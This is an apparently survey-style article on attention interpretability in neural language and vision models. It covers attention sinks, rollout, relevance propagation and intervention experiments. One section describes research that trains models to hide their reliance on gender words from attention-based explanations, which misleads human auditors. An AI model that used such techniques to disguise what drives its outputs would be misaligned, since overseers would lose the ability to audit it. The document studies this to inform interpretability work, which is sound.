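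JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the predicted probabilities. The limit on this change, ε, was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the original ones was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model's score stayed at 0.01.

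There were exceptions. When the model predicted diabetes from hospital records, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the record are enough to predict the diagnosis.

### Erasing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier test. They asked only whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the classifier, whatever words those states represent. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final classification step.

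In one set of models, the last attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences. Across four datasets, erasing the most attended sentence changed the model's decision, while erasing a random sentence did not, in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts. The reverse happened in fewer than 3%. Large weights therefore carried some information about a sentence's importance. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, perhaps because several sentences supported the same answer.

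Serrano and Smith then erased items until the decision changed, either in order of attention or in order of gradient. If attention ranked importance well, few other orders should change the decision with fewer erasures. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better, which agrees with what Jain and Wallace found in their model without recurrence. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and a poor way to find the smallest set of inputs behind a decision.

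### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so their search could adjust 179 weights to match one probability. The success of such a search is unsurprising and doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights.

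Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrains the model. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, where F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets, because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. One of them was the newsgroup set, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

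The second test retrains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar across runs on the short film reviews of SST. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less striking.

For the third test they trained an adversary, a complete second model that imitates the first model's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible:

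$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original model, KL is another measure of distance between weights, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the two models' weights apart. On IMDB, an adversary with an average JSD of 0.615 from the original still had an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 with a similarly distant adversary. So a properly trained model can have very different attention and predict equally well, but not on every task.

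The last test gives the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without access to its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
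| Word-by-word model, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple model more than its own did, and the adversary's were much worse on three of the four tasks. This refutes the idea that learned weights are arbitrary. The result is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because a good list of sentiment words would also help the simple model, whether or not the LSTM relied on those words. The adversary's weights might fail because its LSTM can move information into the hidden states of uninformative words, where a word-by-word model has no access to it.

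Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the comparison with the adversary also depends on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason the same way. If the models reason differently, each attention map could faithfully describe its own model. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) add in *Staying True to Your Word* that training the adversary to copy the original model's mistakes limits how differently it can work.

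### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Jain and Wallace argued that the words "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention offers one explanation among several possible ones, so a second doesn't make the first false. This is logically right, since if a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", either word could be enough for a negative verdict. Jain and Wallace had already allowed for this possibility. But it doesn't make "was" a plausible explanation, because the word gives no reason to dislike a film.

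Tutek and Šnajder explain why a word like "was" can work. Because the weights sum to 1, the classifier's score before conversion to a probability is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would get alone:

$$w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

If every hidden state would score 3 on its own, their weighted average also scores 3, whatever the attention weights are. Tutek and Šnajder found something close to this in their LSTMs. On a set of news articles, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. The LSTM had already spread the answer across the hidden states of most words, so attention had little to select.

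They then added a training penalty that kept each hidden state close to its own word. The average fell to 0.615, and shuffling the weights now lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while normal performance fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. So the weights could be changed with little effect largely because of how the encoder had been trained. In the models trained without the penalty, neither the original map nor the altered one is much evidence of where the answer came from.

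Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task. When the input is a single text, they argued, attention acts as a simple gate on the hidden states. In one of their models, shuffling the attention weights lowered scores by 0.9 to 7.8 points on four single-text tasks, but by 41.0 points on SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that attention can be an explanation in tasks with two texts and in translation.

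However, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) also trained an LSTM on SNLI in *Order in the Court*, and its accuracy was 80.7% with learned attention weights and 80.4% with equal ones. The results probably differ because the models are designed differently. In the model of Vashishth and colleagues, the second sentence reaches the classifier only through the attention weights on the first. Training with equal weights removes the second sentence completely, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. The model of Neely and colleagues passes both sentences to the classifier directly. Whether attention matters therefore depends at least as much on the architecture as on the task.

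### Training a model to hide what it uses

All these tests started from large weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a small weight shows that a model ignored a word. They chose words that a model needs, such as "he" and "she", and penalised attention to them during training:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_t\Big)$$

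where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of chosen words. The penalty is 0.69λ when these words receive half the weight, and close to zero when they receive almost none.

One task was to identify a person's gender from a biography that the researchers had labelled by its pronouns alone. Without the penalty, an LSTM put 96.8% of its attention on gender words and was always right. With the penalty, that share fell below a millionth of a percent and the model was still always right. An LSTM without access to those words was right only 63.3% of the time, so the penalised model must have used them. BERT, a transformer, gave similar results. The method failed for the smaller models on one sentiment task, where the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

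To find out how the models did this, Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the gender words to exactly zero after training. The LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly because it had copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. A model without recurrence couldn't copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead made the vectors of the gender words longer, so that even a tiny weight passed on enough information. A token's contribution therefore doesn't depend on its weight alone.

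They then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students, who judged whether gender had influenced a prediction of "physician" or "surgeon". The students thought it had for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the trustworthiness of the ordinary highlighting at 3.00 and the manipulated highlighting at 2.67. The study is tiny, but it shows that an explanation can be plausible and unfaithful. An auditor can't conclude from small attention weights alone that a model ignored a word. Ordinary training doesn't include the penalty used to manipulate attention, so the result doesn't show that attention in ordinary models conceals which words they rely on.

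*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), a larger study with people, divided 180 volunteers into nine groups and showed them predictions by VGG-16, an image classifier with no attention layers. Five groups saw saliency maps, which are heat maps that the study calls attention-based explanations. These groups were no better at anticipating when the classifier would be right or wrong than a group that saw no explanations. Two kinds of explanation based on concepts or on altered images did help. This is evidence that heat maps may be of little use to people without training, but despite its title, the study didn't test attention weights or whether any explanation was faithful.

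### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

In the recurrent classifiers, attention happens once, just before the output. A transformer has many layers and heads, so there is no single row of attention weights to treat as the explanation. By the later layers, each token's hidden state mixes in information from other tokens, and the residual connections carry information past every head. Changing the attention weights in one layer also changes the queries and keys in all later ones. Jain and Wallace could keep the hidden states fixed while they changed the attention weights, but in a transformer this is possible only at the last layer. Serrano and Smith noted that they had not tested multi-head attention, self-attention or lower layers.

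The available comparisons don't all support the same conclusion. When Neely and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, with equal attention weights, its accuracy on MNLI, another task with two sentences, fell from 0.779 to 0.599. An LSTM's accuracy fell only from 0.667 to 0.659. The transformer evidently depends much more on attention, although part of the drop may come from disturbing a network pre-trained with normal attention. But the mixing problem could get worse with depth. In a preliminary experiment by Tutek and Šnajder, shuffling the weights on IMDB lowered performance by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

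Correlation is an even poorer test for transformers. Neely and colleagues compared five other explanation methods and found that their average τ with one another was 0.43 for the LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. Attention combined across DistilBERT's layers agreed with those methods slightly more, at 0.17, so its low agreement with them isn't evidence against it.

Sinks also make erasure results harder to interpret. The sliding-window experiment erased Llama 2's first tokens much as Serrano and Smith erased hidden states, and by that test those tokens would be extremely important. But replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the words themselves hardly mattered. Erasing a token tests whether the model needs something at that position, while testing whether the model uses the token's content involves replacing that content.

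### Claims, baselines and interventions

The dispute ended unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable, and Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, sees no guarantee that attention will explain a model regardless of the task. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued against seeking a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation simplifies the model and some counterexample will always exist. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input.

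Testing attention as an explanation requires a precise claim, because "the model attended to this word" could mean that the word's hidden state affected the output, that the word itself did, or that the word counted in favour of the predicted answer. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show on their own that a word counted in favour of the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the most attended input and checked whether the model's confidence fell, as it should if that input had supported the answer. In many cases it rose. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine methods they tested, which included methods for transformers. Some later work makes a narrower claim. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats attention in a language model as a "routing" signal, not as direct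 evidence of use.

A claim about whether attention explains a prediction also needs a baseline. Using equal weights tests whether a model needs its learned attention, retraining from other random seeds shows how much the weights vary by chance, and erasing random inputs shows how easily the prediction changes anyway. Without the equal-weights baseline, the newsgroup results looked like strong evidence against attention as an explanation.

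Finally, researchers need to intervene on a model to support a claim that it used something, because two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong. If they choose the attention weights freely, they may pick weights that the model would never produce. A trained adversary avoids this by producing its own weights, but it is a different model. Researchers have since intervened on particular heads and inputs in language models, which allows narrower claims than one about whether attention as a whole is an explanation.

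## How far does a large attention weight overstate a token's contribution?

A token with a large attention weight still contributes little to a head's output if its value is short, as a sink's value usually is. In the worked example, suppose that the first token's value has length 0.05 and each of the others has length 5:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value | Weight times length |
|---|---|---|---|
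| 1 (the sink) | 0.948 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| 2, 3 and 4, each | 0.017 | 5 | 0.087 |

The sink has 55 times the attention weight of any other token but contributes only about half as much as any other token. It accounts for 15% of the sum of the four lengths in the last column.

The direction of the values also matters. If the values of tokens 2, 3 and 4 all point the same way, together they add a vector of length 0.260. If token 4's value points the opposite way, with all weights and lengths unchanged, it cancels token 3's contribution, and the three together add a vector of length only 0.087.

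### The separator token in BERT

BERT's input has a separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the model on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text, most of them 128 tokens long with two separators each. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the two separators would receive about 1/64 of the weight, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

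Clark and colleagues thought that a head probably attends to a separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to a separator. The separators seemed less likely to be collecting information about the passage for other heads to read, because they gave over 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other, and so could take in little from the words. Clark and colleagues also found that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separators hardly affected BERT's training loss.

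Short values would explain that last result. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the head's output for token *i*, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

which is small whenever $v_j$ is short, however large the weight. Clark and colleagues did not measure the values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did so on the same Wikipedia data. They measured a token's contribution as the length of the vector it adds:

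$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value, and $W_O$ is the head's part of the layer's output matrix. The separators contributed little by this measure, despite their large weights. The table gives the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of $f(x)$.

| Token type | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Class token at the start | −0.34 |
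| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

When a separator gets more weight, its vector tends to be shorter, and the two effects largely cancel. Ordinary words show almost no such pattern, so their weights are less misleading. Even so, an attention map can't show that BERT gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones (the correlation between length and rarity is 0.75), because their weights are about the same.

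Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution and compared the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Weights did worse partly because the token marking the end of the sentence often had a large weight but a short vector. Closer agreement with human alignments makes the contribution measure more plausible, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the measure describes the model's computation more accurately.

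### Adding direction

Multiplying weight by length can't reveal cancellation, because a length is never negative. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's vector points along the output it helps to form:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the output matrix and $o_i$ is the output. These contribution weights sum to 1, and a token that opposes the output gets a negative one. In the worked example, suppose that tokens 2, 3 and 4 point the same way and the sink points the opposite way. The output has length 0.213, each of the three tokens has a contribution weight of 0.407, and the sink has −0.222.

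If token 4's vector also reverses direction, the output shrinks to 0.039 and the contribution weights become 2.20, 2.20, −2.20 and −1.20. A head can therefore have large contribution weights just because its output is close to zero. To avoid this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone mostly use the output of the whole layer for $o_i$, so the contributions of all heads together sum to 1 and those of an idle head are very small.

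In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the contribution. That is a fifth of what its weight suggests, though still far more than an even share in a text of a few hundred tokens. These figures may be wrong, because the same table gives identical numbers for the 3-billion-parameter model, which looks like a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the first token's contribution was 24.3%, higher than the 14.7% found by multiplying weight by vector length. Including direction therefore doesn't always reduce the sink's share, contrary to what Cunningham and Muça Cirone say.

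They also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means all the variation is explained, and the three factors together score 1 by definition.

| Factors used | First token | All later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight and length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length and direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

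The attention weight is a rough guide to how much a later token contributes, and a much better one once direction is known, but it is almost useless for the first token.

The directions follow a pattern. The first token's values had a cosine of about −0.2 with the values of other tokens, which had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that many small weights on similar values would otherwise add up to unwanted drift, and that the sink cancels some of it. If the sink has weight *a*, they approximate the length of a head's output by

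$$\|o\|^2 \approx a^2\|v_s\|^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2\kappa^2$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value, κ is the length of the average of the other values, and γ is the dot product of that average with $v_s$. When γ is negative, the output is shortest at a weight below 1. How much this matters depends on the sink's value. With lengths of 0.05 and 5 and a cosine of −0.2, the shortest output comes at a weight of 0.998, so the opposition makes almost no difference. If the sink's value had length 1, it would come at 0.929. Cancellation can be important only in heads where the sink's value isn't very short.

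When Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled the sink's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily, which suggests that the value is useful. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, report that setting the value to zero reduces performance very little. Both can be true if the rise in perplexity is small, but the results may also differ because the experiments cover different models and layers.

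### Leaving the sink out of the map

A simpler remedy is to delete the sink's column from the attention map and rescale each row to sum to 1. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, notes that many studies exclude special tokens, much as Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to GPT-2's first token. Rescaling makes the remaining pattern easier to see, but it hides whether the head is doing anything. When the sink has weight *a* and a value close to zero, the head's output is 1 − *a* times the weighted average of the other values, as in the earlier formula for switching a head off. The rescaled map shows the weights in that average but omits the factor 1 − *a*, which acts as a gate on the head, as Fu, Zeng and colleagues point out. In the worked example, the gate is 0.052 and the rescaled weights are 0.333 each. A head with no sink that spread its attention evenly over the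 same three tokens would have an identical map but an output 19 times as large.

Rescaled rows aren't comparable even within one head, because the gate differs from row to row. The head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes is nearly idle for most tokens, but after rescaling, every row would look equally active. Showing the gate next to each row or leaving the remaining weights unscaled would solve this.

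Including the sink can make attention look more focused than it is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy of attention was 1.21 with the first token included, equivalent to even attention over about three tokens. Without the first token it was 2.61, equivalent to even attention over about 14 tokens.

Deleting the column also treats the sink as adding nothing. The broadcast sinks in image models have value vectors of ordinary length, so deleting their columns discards a real contribution.

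### Attention rollout

The measures so far describe one layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wanted to trace attention back to the input through all the layers below. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

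$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

where $W_l$ is the average attention map of layer *l*. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and compared attention with the effect of replacing each input word by an "unknown" marker. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout helped much less in DistilBERT on a sentiment task, where correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

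That six-layer encoder had no causal mask. Suppose that a causal model has two layers, both with the four-token attention map from the worked example. For token 4, rollout gives:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.474 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.509 |
| After two layers | 0.723 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.259 |

The 0.723 is the sum of four routes to token 1. The route through token 1 adds 0.474, those through tokens 2 and 3 add 0.004 each, and the one through token 4 adds 0.241. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. After twelve such layers, rollout would give token 1 more than 99.9% of the weight, even though its value contributed less than any other token's in every layer.

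Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours the first tokens in models with a causal mask, and recommended correcting for how many positions can attend to each token. That correction would remove only part of the problem, because the mask alone would give the first token 0.255 if attention were even in both layers, and the rest of the 0.723 comes from the sink. *ASAP* (2026), a method for discarding unneeded tokens in image models, uses this accumulation to rank tokens by how close they are to the sink.

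A sink also makes the rows of a rollout map look alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure the largest difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

In the example, κ falls from 0.53 after one layer to 0.28 after two. Biccari and colleagues prove that when κ is small, every row is close to the same average row, so the map is nearly the same for every attending token. In their transformers, which predicted people's age from blood measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Multiplying attention matrices can produce this similarity without any learning, so a clear common pattern in a rollout map isn't evidence that the model has learned to rely on the tokens it highlights. They therefore use rollout only to describe attention, and point out that it leaves out values, output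 matrices, normalisation and feed-forward networks.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If two inputs add 4 and 2 to an output with a relevance of 6, they receive relevance scores of 4 and 2. The total relevance is meant to stay the same from layer to layer, apart from what biases absorb, so that the final scores add up to the prediction.

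Relevance is harder to divide up in attention because attention multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input. One version, conservative propagation, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. Suppose that the values in the worked example are single positive numbers, 0.05 for the sink and 5 for each other token, and that the head's output has a relevance of 10. The sink then receives 1.5 and each of the other tokens 2.8, despite the sink's large weight.

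Another version, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance to the attention weights and passes it on to the queries and keys. This can credit a token for attracting attention or directing it elsewhere, but the equal split makes the scores depend partly on the order of the arithmetic. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6, even though the result and the effect of removing any number are the same.

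They then compared several methods in BERT with leave-one-out scores, masking one token at a time. The figures are correlations.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Holding the weights fixed gave much better agreement on the short reviews but made almost no difference on the long ones. AttnLRP did slightly better (0.83 against 0.79) in another test on the short reviews, which removed many words in order of relevance. The choice of test therefore affects which version looks more faithful.

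Relevance propagation with fixed weights also misses an ordinary sink's main effect, which is to keep the other tokens' weights small. If the first token were removed from the worked example, each other token's contribution would rise from 0.087 to 1.67. A leave-one-out test would count that as a large effect, but the sink's relevance is small because its value is short. The weight times the value's length and the contribution weight both omit this effect for the same reason.

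Normalisation causes a similar difficulty because it depends on the whole hidden state. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that transformer versions of the method therefore usually hold the normalisation statistics fixed as well. They then can't credit a massive activation for shrinking all the other entries of a sink's hidden state. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that the total also fails to add up if a method ignores the relevance of position vectors added to the input. In GPT-2, the sink depends almost entirely on the first position's vector, so scores for the words alone would leave out its main source.

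A relevance map can also look convincing when the method doesn't preserve total relevance. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP in the obvious way to image models that process a picture at several resolutions. The total relevance fell to exactly zero in some models and grew several times over in others, but the maps still highlighted the right object.

### What no measure of contribution settles

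Earlier layers mix information between tokens, so a large contribution from the word "bank" in layer 20 may consist mostly of information those layers copied from "river". Both Kobayashi and colleagues' measure and contribution weights identify which position supplied a vector, but not where the vector's content came from.

Feed-forward networks then change that content, but rollout omits them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares ALTI-Logit with relevance propagation. ALTI-Logit traces the output of attention back to input tokens, but stops at each feed-forward network and reports that network's contribution separately. Relevance propagation continues through these networks, but it treats parts of the model as if they were linear.

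A large share of one layer's attention output may also have little effect on the prediction. In the example with an output of length 0.213, three tokens supplied about 41% each. If the head adds this output to a hidden state of length 20, the whole output is only about 1% as long as the hidden state, and later layers may not use it or may cancel it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score input features, concludes that all such methods rely on assumptions and that most of the scores don't estimate what would happen if someone changed the input.

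A small contribution can also be misleading. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens from four language models by setting their values to zero, and contribution weights identified both the important and the dispensable tokens better than attention weights did. Their main tests exempted sinks from removal. Without that exemption, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first. Most of the measures had ranked its several sinks among the most dispensable tokens.

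## Does changing a model's attention change its output?

Changing a trained model's attention sometimes changes its output completely and sometimes hardly at all. Taking weight away from a sink often has little effect if the weight ends up on another sink. Disrupting a head that fetches information the task needs can stop the model from doing the task. An attention map doesn't show in advance which will happen, so researchers have to make the change and compare the result with a control.

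### Shifting attention to function words

Function words such as "the" and "of", along with punctuation, might act as relays that hold information about the words before them. If so, a model that attended to them more should make better use of earlier text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models. They added a constant to the scores of these tokens in every head and layer:

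$$A'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij} + B_j)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual scaled score, and $B_j$ is δ for a function word or punctuation mark and 0 for anything else. The control was the same model with δ = 0.

At the largest setting, δ = 2, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each token gained only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of attention. Dangal and Shakya describe this as redistributing 16% to 24% of attention, but those figures are the relative increases in the token's weight.

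The predicted improvement did not occur. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant change. OPT did slightly better over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs.

This is weaker evidence against the relay idea than it seems. Dangal and Shakya checked only at a distance of five tokens that attention had moved, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 or more. A δ of 2 multiplies a token's term in softmax by 7.4, so the weights should have risen far more than 24% unless these tokens already held most of the attention. The results are also in percentage points of "degradation", which the methods section defines only by how attention weights fall with distance, so it is unclear how much they reflect the models'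 predictions.

In a separate test, the models had to pick out a made-up name from an earlier sentence. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. Attention fell faster with distance in Llama, so its lower accuracy is what the decline in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite. Their view is better supported by the finding that both models retrieved names more accurately at longer distances, where attention was lower. This evidence is also uncertain, because the competing facts were further apart at those distances.

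Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain, not how much attention they receive. *BOS Summary*, which lets the BOS token carry information about the prompt, offers better evidence that a token's content can matter more than the attention it receives. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention to the BOS token fell by only 2 percentage points, but the average score on four text benchmarks was 3.6 points above the best competing method. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which also takes images, it fell by 52 percentage points and the gain was 1.4 points. The models were tested on different benchmarks, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the attention shift was clearly a poor guide to the benefit.

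### Removing sinks from an image

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and passes them to a language model together with a written question. People often treat attention from the question to the image as a record of which parts of the image the model used. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for image tokens that received at least 100 times an even share of this attention but lay outside the object the question was about. In seven of ten models, these sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention to the image.

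The image sinks' keys pointed in much the same direction as the key of the text sink, which is usually the first token of the prompt. To test whether this direction makes a token a sink, Zhang and colleagues removed it from the image sinks' keys at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. The image sinks' share of the attention to the image fell from 68% to zero, whereas removing a random direction left it at 66%. Zhang and colleagues also gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key. Those tokens' share rose from zero to 97%, compared with 4% when they were given a random key of the same length.

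They then edited the sinks' keys at every layer:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Here *u* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the text sink's key, and *m* is the median of $k \cdot u$ over all image tokens. The edit does not change queries or values, so it removes only a sink's unusual pull on attention and keeps its content. The table shows the results on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large images, for the four models with clear image sinks and full causal attention.

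| Model | Largest share on one image token | Most-attended image token is on the object | Share on text sink | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

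The attention map changed a great deal, but the models gave the same answer to between 94% and 99% of the questions. The attention that the image sinks lost went to the text sink. The object received no more attention than before, and it became the most-attended place in many images only because the sinks no longer received more.

The answers barely changed because the edit replaced one small contribution to the attention output with a similar one. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were short and pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's.

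Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B would answer more accurately if the sinks' attention weight were spread over the other image tokens. Attention to the object rose to as much as 2.6 times its previous level, but accuracy stayed flat. In InternVL3.5-8B, attention to the object doubled or tripled, and accuracy again stayed flat. This is a more demanding test than removing the sinks, because it moved weight onto content that the question was about.

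The cleaned map was still useful for choosing which part of the image to enlarge. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a crop around the most-attended region missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% with the cleaned one. The original map therefore contained information about where the object was, but the sinks obscured it. When the researchers gave models the crop as a second image, accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the original.

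In Google's Gemma 4 models, most layers use a sliding window that can't reach back from the question to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the attention output in their layers. The edit changed the 12-billion-parameter model's answers to 15% of the questions. But it only reduced the largest share of attention on a single image token from 15% to 13%, so the experiment doesn't show what removing these sinks would do.

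### Suppressing sinks in image generators

In image generators, sinks can affect the output without affecting its measured quality. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* tested Stable Diffusion 3, which refines noise into a picture over many steps and has text and image tokens attend to one another in the same layers. At each step, the researchers found the token that received the most attention in each head and reduced its weight to nearly zero. This was almost never the token at the first position, and more than 99.9% of the sinks were text tokens. Even in the layer where sinks were strongest, the top token received only about 9.5% of the attention, much less than a typical sink in a language model.

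Across 553 prompts, suppressing these tokens in that layer changed an automatic score of how well the image matched the prompt. The change was −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). A score that predicts which images people prefer also barely changed. Suppressing the tokens in three layers at once gave similar results, and a smaller test on another image generator, SDXL, found no loss in the match to the prompt.

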